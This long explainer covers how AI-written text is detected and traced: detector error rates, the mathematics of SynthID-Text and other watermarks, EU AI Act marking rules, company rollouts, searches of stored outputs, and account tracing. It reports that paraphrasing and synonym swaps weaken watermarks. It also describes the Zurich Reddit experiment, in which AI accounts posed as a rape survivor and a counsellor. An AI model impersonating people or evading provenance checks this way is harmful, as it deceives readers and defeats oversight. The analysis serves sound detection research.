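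Human judges fare poorly under the same arithmetic. Russell and colleagues' five experts caught an average of 87% of machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. At those rates, if one text in 20 is machine-written, more than half of a lone expert's accusations are false. The panel's majority vote wrongly flagged none of 150 human articles, but that result is still consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 2%. Each expert charged $2 per article, so a panel verdict costs $10, compared with roughly 38 cents for Pangram 4.1 on a document of average length.

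A low average false positive rate can also hide a few people whom the detector flags repeatedly. Suppose one writer in 1,000 has a natural style so like a model's that the detector flags 4% of their work, and it never flags anyone else. The overall false positive rate is then 0.004%, almost exactly the advertised rate. But if this writer submits 25 pieces, the chance of at least one false accusation is 64%. Testing the writer's work from before 2022 would give much better evidence about that risk than the average does.

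Some disputes of this kind are already public. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 with a story that Pangram flagged almost in full. He says the story is entirely his own work. Earlier that year, the literary magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written a story the magazine had published. Desai and colleagues note that the story's author, since cleared of misconduct, went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize.

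Some disagreements come from different definitions rather than errors. One benchmark in Desai and colleagues' collection counts a human text as machine prose after a model has changed about 2% of its words, whereas Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. A pupil who used a chatbot to tidy an essay could therefore be accused of cheating under one rule but not the other, even if everyone agreed on what the pupil had done.

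Writers are also changing their own prose in response. The Week quotes the journalist Alex Kirshner, who writes a lot, uses AI and worries about having picked up a chatbot's way of thinking. Kirshner now runs every article through Pangram before publishing it and has rewritten his own sentences so that it doesn't flag them as AI-written.

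## Do watermarks survive training for a human style?

Most of the detectors and readers described so far rely on habits that distinguish a model's prose from a person's, and training can change those habits. A watermark doesn't depend on them. If an operator's software adds the watermark as the model generates text, training for a human style leaves the method intact, though it can strengthen or weaken the signal by changing how predictable each word is. A watermark that the model itself has learned to produce is less secure, because later training can undo it.

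### How SynthID-Text works

Google watermarks the text of its Gemini chatbot with SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in full. It changes only how the software draws each token from the model's probabilities, not the model itself.

For every new token, the software combines the four most recent tokens with a secret key to produce a number called a seed. It uses the seed to give each token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, and the scores look random to anyone without the key. The software then draws two candidates from the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. The full method repeats this as a knockout tournament with new scores in each round. With three rounds, eight candidates enter and the last one left becomes the next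 token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

The operator can check a text without the language model by recomputing the seeds from the key and the words, looking up each token's score, and averaging the scores over all tokens and all rounds. Unmarked text should average about 1/2, and marked text should average more.

One round changes the probability of a token *x* from *p*(*x*) to

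$$p'(x)=p(x)\,\big[1+g(x)-G\big]$$

where *g*(*x*) is the token's score and *G* is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Anthropic, which uses a version of the same method, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model finds "overcast" and "grey" equally likely. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, *G* is 1/2 and the probability of "overcast" rises to 75%. If the scores are the other way round, it falls to 25%, and if they are equal, it stays at 50%. Averaged over many seeds, "overcast" still appears half the time. A reader without the key therefore has no unusual word frequencies to notice, and neither does a stylistic detector.

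This also means a developer can tune a model to please readers and still mark its text. Google tested the watermark on live Gemini traffic, comparing about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within chance. Raters who compared a smaller model's marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions had no significant preference. The watermark does make a model's answers to a repeated question more alike, because the same four words always produce the same seed.

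### Why the signal depends on choice

When a model is nearly certain of the next word, both candidates will be the same token and the tournament has nothing to decide. The size of this effect is easy to work out for a single round. Let *C* be the chance that two draws produce the same token. If they do, the winner's expected score is 1/2. If the two tokens differ, at least one of them scores 1 in three cases out of four, so the winner's expected score is 3/4. Together,

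$$E[\text{score}]=\frac{C}{2}+\frac{3(1-C)}{4}=\frac12+\frac{1-C}{4}$$

The average score of *n* unmarked tokens has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), so marked text lies (1 − *C*)√*n*/2 standard deviations above chance. *C* is 0.5 when the model chooses between two equally likely words, and about 0.9 when it gives one word a probability of about 95%.

| *C* | Standard deviations above chance, 400 tokens | Share of 400-token texts caught at 1% false positives | Tokens needed to catch 95% |
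|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | over 99% | 120 |
| 0.5 | 5 | over 99% | 250 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 75% | 690 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9% | 6,300 |

More rounds help detection, but each adds less than the one before. In the example with "overcast" and "grey", the first round raises the expected score by 0.125 and the second by only 0.109, because half the time the first round has already tilted the odds to three to one. Two rounds would put 400 such tokens 6.6 standard deviations above chance, compared with 5 for one round. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) measured this effect in a small instruction-tuned Llama model that carried several watermarks at once. The entropy of its word choices, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, fell with every added layer, and fell faster with stronger layers. SynthID-Text with 30 rounds is therefore more sensitive than the table suggests, but it still depends on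 the model having a choice of words.

Anthropic illustrates the same limit with the title of Isaac Newton's Principia Mathematica. After "Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark can't influence the choice. Code contains many such places, though its comments leave more freedom, and proofreading leaves hardly any freedom at all. Claude might return a 400-token essay in which it chose only 20 tokens, each between two equally good options. One round of the tournament would then move the total score by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

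A detector can try to skip predictable tokens, where the model had few likely options. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), a model added a watermark while rephrasing passages by Charles Dickens. Skipping predictable tokens helped in only a minority of the set-ups, and never by more than 20%. In the same experiments, larger models wrote better text at a given watermark strength, but only small models could reach the highest strengths.

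### What style training does to the signal

Training for a human style can raise or lower *C*. For example, if preference tuning turns an even choice between two words into a 95 to 5 choice, the signal from 400 such choices drops from 5 standard deviations to about 1, even with the same key, software and detector.

Training towards human text is less predictable. In the earlier calculation for DPO with human text always preferred, the result depended on β. The table applies that calculation to a choice between two words and shows how many standard deviations above chance 400 such choices would lie after one round of the tournament.

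| β | People use the word 40% of the time, the model 20% | People use it 20% of the time, the model 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 |

Training a model towards human choices strengthens the watermark where those choices are more evenly split than the model's, and weakens it where they are more consistent. If training severely overshoots, the model makes the same choice every time, which destroys the watermark in both cases. The first case is probably more common, since people generally use a wider range of words and phrases than assistants do, but this is a guess about averages.

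A watermark depends on how predictable each word is to the model writing the text. Binoculars labelled almost all of the news articles by Pedrotti and colleagues' tuned Llama as human because their wording scored as highly unpredictable, but it measures predictability with other models. The tuned Llama may have given high probability to words that those models rated as unlikely, so the Binoculars result doesn't show whether a watermark would survive the tuning.

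There is some direct evidence that ordinary tuning lowers the entropy of a model's output. *WatME* (2023) found that aligned models' answers had markedly lower entropy than unaligned models' answers, both on school mathematics problems and on questions that invite common misconceptions, and it treats this as an obstacle to watermarking. Dathathri and colleagues also list RLHF, along with greater size and capability, among the things that can reduce entropy.

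Still, tuned models leave enough choice of words for watermarks to work. Dathathri and colleagues ran their main detection tests on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Mistral. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tested two other sampling watermarks on three tuned models and reported F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.96, but with false positive rates of 6% to 10%, which are too high to justify accusing anyone. It also tested generating two watermarked answers and keeping the one that a reward model preferred, which changed F1 by less than 0.01, so selecting among finished answers does little to weaken the watermark. To measure the effect of tuning itself, researchers could apply the same watermark key to the base, assistant and human-style versions of a model and compare the average watermark scores of equally long answers to the same prompts.

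Watermarks also avoid a problem with stylistic detectors, which may repeatedly flag a person who naturally writes like a chatbot. A human text's watermark score depends on a key the writer has never seen, so formal or polished human writing is no more likely to score highly than any other human writing. The main exceptions are passages copied from watermarked text and stock phrases, which get the same scores every time someone uses them.

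For the same reason, pooling works much better with watermarks than with stylistic scores. Suppose an operator posts chatbot comments of 40 tokens each, with *C* at 0.5. A detector using one round of the tournament would flag about 22% of single comments at a false positive rate of 1%, but the combined score for ten comments would be 5 standard deviations above chance. The watermark wouldn't reveal whose account had produced them, though.

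### Watermarks inside the model

The watermarks discussed so far are applied by whoever runs the model. Developers of *open-weight* models, such as Llama and Gemma, let anyone download the trained parameters. Users run these models on their own machines with whatever sampling software they like, and the developer can't make them include the watermarking step. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a watermark difficult to enforce. The models that Pedrotti and colleagues tuned were open-weight.

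One response is to train the model so that ordinary sampling produces watermarked text. *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a language model together with a detector for its text. The paper tested this method on a pretrained model that completed news articles and a safety-tuned model that answered questions. The models differed in both task and training, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of tuning.

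A learned watermark is a tendency to choose certain words, and training a model towards human text can change that tendency. Suppose that one of two equally suitable words raises the detector's score, and the model has learned to pick that word 62.5% of the time. People pick it 50% of the time because they don't know about the detector. In the ideal DPO solution with β at 1, the tuned model also picks it 50% of the time, so the watermark is gone. With β at 2, the rate is 56%, so part of the watermark remains. With β at 0.5, the rate is 37.5%, so the model now avoids such words as strongly as it used to favour them. The watermark can be lost even if nobody tries to remove it, because the model is trained towards human writing, which doesn't contain it.

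With a sampling watermark, the software would apply its scores to the tuned model's new probabilities, so the text would be watermarked from the first sentence.

Real training may stop well before it erases a learned watermark. *SLIM* (2026) tested another kind of learned watermark, which uses a statistical test to check whether a model picked up particular marked sequences during training. Further training on 200,000 ordinary sequences weakened the result, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, weakened it more than full fine-tuning did. RLHF had little effect. All three marked sequences that the researchers tracked remained detectable.

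That is encouraging for learned marks in general, but it is limited evidence about style training. Identifying a model from a few special sequences is easier than marking every paragraph it writes, and the RLHF experiment used a standard preference dataset whose preferred answers weren't human-written. There is no strong reason yet to expect a text watermark to last in an open-weight model tuned on novels or news articles.

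### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the type of content.

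The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives providers a detailed way to meet the duty. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, though the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have assessed it as adequate. According to the Commission, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

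For most content that people can share online, the code requires two layers of marking, one of which is signed metadata. Free-form text is just a string of characters and can't carry metadata, so the code requires only an imperceptible watermark. Signatories must watermark any free-form text longer than 200 tokens, although, according to the code, the watermark may be less reliable there than in very long text. Their tests must cover different lengths and subjects, as well as common changes such as paraphrasing and translation. These requirements apply whether or not the text sounds human.

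The code allows detectors that work without a mark, a category that would include Pangram, as an optional extra, but describes them as not yet mature enough to meet the law's standards. That judgment is easier to defend for models tuned to write like particular people, where these detectors missed almost all of the text, than for ordinary chatbot prose, where their results were near-perfect.

Providers must offer a way to check for their marks, usually free of charge. But for free-form text, they may restrict the check to verified users with a legitimate need, because a doubtful result could mislead the public. The code lists regulators, police, journalists, researchers and educational organisations among these users. A school could therefore apply for access, but a pupil who wanted to contest the result might be unable to run the check independently.

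The watermark is separate from the visible label that readers may see on a published article. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark can flag text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking, while a publisher can sometimes run an entirely AI-written article without a label. The objection to flagging proofread text is right in principle, but it matters less for light corrections, which rarely leave enough signal to detect, as the 20-token example shows. It matters more for heavy editing, where Claude chooses many of the words and the person supplies the ideas.

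### What companies had done by December 2026

The watermark that Anthropic announced in August applies worldwide because the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to the EU. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including many from before the law took effect. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain sampling settings. The detector was in private preview for the kinds of organisations named in the code and for some businesses with their own legal duties.

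According to Anthropic, a positive result means Claude probably handled the text at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Claude's translation of a person's essay, for example, carries a strong watermark because Claude chose every word. A negative result means even less, since the text could be short, factual or heavily rewritten, or could come from another company's model with a different key. The watermark contains no information about the user or the conversation.

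OpenAI followed on 5 October with its own method, textGrain. Its lead author, Xiang Li, explained the method with a simplified example in an interview for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a China Science Daily report (樊, 2026). In the example, a model is equally likely to describe the weather as warm or cold. Half of the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys stays at 50%. Over 400 such choices, someone with the key would expect the favoured word about 280 times instead of 200, which is 8 standard deviations above chance.

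Some earlier watermarks let the key and the preceding words determine the choice completely, which made repeated answers too similar. TextGrain limits how much the watermark may reduce the model's freedom to choose words. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy. Tilting it to 70–30 leaves 0.88 bits, while fixing the word leaves none. Preserving some freedom matters for a model that should write like people, since a lack of variety can itself become a recognisable trait.

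At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. If the model had the same amount of choice of wording in every passage, 80% at 200 tokens would imply about 98% at 400. The shortfall would be expected if some passages leave the model much less choice than others. Detection was noticeably worse in mathematics, where fewer wordings are possible.

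Edits weakened the watermark more. In a test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%. In this type of watermark, changing a word can also disturb the scores of the words after it, because their seeds depend on the preceding words. If another company's model rewrites the text and adds its own watermark, the finished text may carry only that second watermark, which identifies the rewriting model instead of the original one.

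OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations", and the company's rollout is narrower than Anthropic's. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex were to watermark text in the EU within weeks, while API customers could choose whether to turn the watermark on. Only approved researchers and professional organisations could apply to use the detector.

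Other signatories have taken different approaches. Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024 and, according to InfoQ (2026), has also released code that lets others add the watermark to open models. Text from Microsoft 365 Copilot carries a watermark from the underlying model, and Microsoft (2026) directs anyone checking for it to the model provider's tools. The watermark in a Copilot document may therefore identify the model's provider rather than the product the writer used.

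Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* appeared on 2 December, the day the grace period ended. It describes a sampling watermark that rotates among several hidden sets of keys to preserve variety, and a detector that caught 91% to 95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. OpenAI reported a false positive rate ten times as high, but the companies used different texts, so the results don't show whose watermark is better.

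The lower rate is useful because each company's detector finds only its own mark. A teacher who wants to know whether any chatbot wrote an essay has to run several checks, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, a human-written essay has almost a 10% chance of triggering at least one. At 0.1% each, the chance is about 1%. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a public signal that shows which detector to use. A public signal would spare the teacher most of the unnecessary checks.

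Watermarks could also cover some of the private models that stylistic detectors miss. For example, OpenAI runs privately tuned versions of GPT-4o on its own servers, so it could watermark every sentence they produce without collecting examples of their style. But under OpenAI's current API rules, it would do so only if the customer asked.

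## What can be traced without examining the wording?

A company that runs a model can keep a copy of everything the model writes and a record of which customer requested it, whether or not it adds a watermark. Training the model to sound human doesn't affect these records, but hardly anyone outside the company can consult them.

### Searching what a model has written

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that providers store every output and let people check suspect texts against the collection. The provider's software finds the stored output most similar to the suspect text and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. The search compares words only to find a matching record, so it doesn't matter whether they sound human. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit on detectors doesn't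 apply either, because it covers only detectors that have nothing but the text.

Krishna and colleagues tested the idea on text that their own paraphrasing model had rewritten. They searched two collections, each with 15 million outputs from a single language model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the search found 97.3% of the paraphrases in a collection based on Project Gutenberg's books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. It found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 words, but the detection rate rose with length and levelled off at around 50 words.

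A method that ranked stored texts by shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, did better than one that compared only meaning. Rare words can survive paraphrasing, since a paraphrased essay about Southampton still has to mention the city. In one of the harder tests, the word-based method detected 95.2% of heavily paraphrased answers, compared with 75.4% for the meaning-based method.

Larger collections make the search harder, because a human text has more chances to resemble something in them. When the Wikipedia collection grew from one million outputs to 15 million, detection of paraphrases fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. ChatGPT had about two billion visits a month in 2023. If every stored output had the same independent chance of matching a human text, a threshold that gave 1% false positives with 15 million outputs would give 74% with two billion. Real outputs overlap in subject, so the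 increase would probably be smaller, but a provider would still need a stricter threshold and would miss more paraphrases. Unaltered copies are much easier to find, since they match perfectly whatever the collection's size. The main risk with exact matching is attributing a famous human text, such as the Gettysburg Address, to a model that has recited it. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data to catch such cases.

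Repeated paraphrasing is a more serious problem. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* reports a later test in which five rounds of it cut the method's accuracy by 75%. It is unclear whether the passages kept their meaning. If they didn't, the paraphrasing failed PAN's test of soundness, and a pupil who relied on it might hand in an essay that no longer answers the question.

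Storage is a minor obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output in 2023 would fill about five terabytes a month, roughly one portable hard disk. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because a search service lets people test guesses about other users' conversations. An employer could submit likely versions of a complaint about a manager and see whether any matched. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend limiting access to trusted users, such as teachers, who agree not to misuse it. Deleting old conversations would protect users further but make old texts impossible to find.

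Each provider can search only its own outputs. Nobody has a central record of what people generate with open-weight models on their own computers.

### What prompts and accounts reveal

A text may contain no sign of the language its author used to request it. OpenAI's February 2026 report, which also described the Rybar network, covers a small group of ChatGPT accounts that drafted English emails, supposedly from a consulting firm in Hong Kong. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Hong Kong. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Recipients of the emails would have seen only the English text and the firm's name.

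Fraudsters can reveal even more when they use a chatbot for office work. The same OpenAI report describes a romance scam that targeted Indonesian men and was very probably run from Cambodia. The scammers had ChatGPT translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and write daily reports on how much money to extract from each victim. Some users who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a likely Chinese influence operation whose accounts asked for code to automate logins and for help with work reports that described their security precautions.

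Shared content is weaker evidence. In another case, an X account had posted images that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. OpenAI judged that this was not enough to prove the two operations were connected.

Account records can mislead too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the credential its software used to reach an AI model, and used it for further attacks for about three weeks. Searching customer records for that key would have led to the victim. Anthropic connected several such criminals to the ShinyHunters extortion group by comparing their methods and aims. It also warns that an attack's sophistication is now weak evidence of who is behind it, because AI lets lone hackers do what once required a skilled team.

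These reports can't show how often monitoring works, because the companies choose which cases to publish and don't say how many operations they missed or how many innocent customers they investigated. OpenAI also saw signs of activity outside its own service. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

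Posting patterns can reveal that one person runs several accounts even when the text suggests otherwise. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where four accounts had written 32.4% of all comments. The accounts worked through posts in order, each commenting in rapid succession, and the study concluded that one person controlled all four. Yet each account's comments were more varied than those of other accounts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258. A search for repetitive text would therefore have made these four look less suspicious than ordinary accounts.

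### The Reddit experiment

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written replies there between November 2024 and March 2025. Some replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B without special training. Others came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned to match the forum's style, using comments that had changed people's minds. The software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, a language model picked the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The reply went up after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours.

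To readers, the accounts looked like ordinary users with relevant experience. The forum's moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that one account posed as a rape survivor and another as a trauma counsellor. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal or professional identity.

The researchers say that users never raised concerns about AI, but the forum's rules may have discouraged such comments. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to clarify that Rule 3 didn't prevent people from discussing the fake accounts named in the announcement. The researchers also reported that users raised no concerns about either the tuned or the untuned models, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning helped hide the source. Tuning didn't make the replies more persuasive either. The tuned model changed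 the original poster's mind in 9% of cases, compared with 17% for the untuned models given the same information.

Reddit's own systems flagged most of the accounts used in the experiment, but the company didn't discover the experiment itself. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from other users. The other 13 kept posting. The moderators say that Reddit removed accounts for breaking its terms of service, but not which signal led to the removals. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company didn't know about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

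The experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and gave them a list of the accounts. The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April.

The obvious behavioural signals were weak. The surviving accounts averaged about one comment each per day. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so a search for accounts that repeatedly appeared together, as on Moltbook, would have found almost nothing. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long, an oddity that might have stood out in an account's history, though Jaidka and Ahmed don't report the equivalent range for human users.

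Reddit could have checked whether the accounts shared devices or network addresses. The model providers probably had the best evidence. The researchers said they wrote none of the comments themselves, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's records, if they still existed, should have contained many of them nearly word for word. Searching those records for one comment could have identified a customer account, and that account's records could have led to comments posted under other names. The prompts could also have raised suspicion. 404 Media published one that instructed a model to infer a Reddit user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and falsely stated that the users had consented. A provider that saw the prompt once might have believed this, but hundreds of such requests from one customer would have been more suspicious.

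The public record still doesn't show which model wrote which comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that this can't be recovered from the released data. A classifier like Sun and colleagues' could probably make good guesses, but nobody outside the research team could check them.

Reddit has since begun labelling permitted automated accounts and, according to Biometric Update, suspicious behaviour such as posting too fast can trigger a check that the user is human. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks use methods such as Face ID and should be rare. They would probably stop a fully automated account, but would have done much less against the Zurich experiment, because a researcher was already reviewing every comment and could have passed the check.

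### Signed files

*Content credentials* are signed records of where a file came from. The main standard is from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a program exports an image, for example, it can attach a record of which tool made the image and how someone edited it. The record includes a *hash*, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one byte changes. The signer signs the record with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and the file hasn't changed since.

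An ordinary reader can check a signed record without the signer's permission. But the record is normally attached to the file, and people tend to copy text out of files. A pupil who copies three paragraphs from a signed PDF into an essay leaves the record behind. Software can hide a signed record in the text itself as invisible characters, but retyping the text removes them, and so do some programs that clean up formatting. A provider could instead publish hashes of everything its model writes, but changing one comma would prevent a match.

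A valid signature also doesn't prove that a person wrote the words. A pupil could paste a chatbot's essay into a word processor that accurately records the pupil as the document's creator. Credentials are more useful to a newspaper that wants to prove an article is its own than to a teacher who suspects an essay isn't the pupil's. The teacher can't infer anything from a missing credential, since most human writing has never had one.

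### Questioning the model

An analyst who can send prompts to an unknown model can ask it the same questions many times and compare how often each answer appears with how often known models give it. Asking the model its name isn't reliable, because the operator can dictate the answer.

Suppose a company claims to run model A but may be running a cheaper model, B. When asked to name a colour, A outputs "blue" 60% of the time and B does so 40% of the time. A single answer is almost useless for telling them apart. With about 95 independent answers, a test that wrongly rejects A only 1% of the time will detect B about 95% of the time. Asking many different questions can provide more evidence, as long as the models' answers differ.

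Unlike stored outputs or account records, this evidence can change when a developer trains a model to sound human. If the tuned model answers "blue" half the time, a test with 95 answers will detect the change only about a third of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time takes nearly 400 answers. A detected change shows only that the model no longer behaves like A, not whether it was built from A. Different instructions or sampling settings can also shift the answers. To trace the model's ancestry, the analyst needs behaviors that last through further training, like those that linked twelve models to DeepSeek-R1.

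The method also works only when an investigator can query the model. The Indonesian romance scam used a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, so an investigator could have sent it test questions. Someone who finds an anonymous letter has no way to get 94 more texts from the model behind it.

### Who can use each signal?

| Signal | Model provider | Platform where the text appears | Outside researcher | Ordinary reader |
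|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs | Yes, for its own models | Only with the provider's help | Only with the provider's help | No |
| Prompts and customer accounts | Yes | No | Only what the provider publishes | No |
| Logins and devices on the platform | No | Yes | No | No |
| Public posting times and histories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a few accounts |
| Content credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the file still has them |
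| Test questions | Yes | If the model can be reached | If the model can be reached | Possible, but laborious |

The strongest signals are split between companies. In the Reddit case, OpenAI and Anthropic could have seen the requests for persuasive replies, and Reddit could see the accounts that posted the replies, but none of them could see both. An outside researcher could collect public comments and pool them for stylistic analysis, but couldn't confirm who was behind them without help from one of the companies.

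Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, which is one way to combine the two kinds of records. Another is a court order, such as the warrant for ChatGPT records in a case where investigators already knew some of the suspect's prompts. A forum user who doubts a comment can report it to the moderators, but in the Zurich experiment the moderators didn't know about the AI-written comments until the researchers wrote to them.
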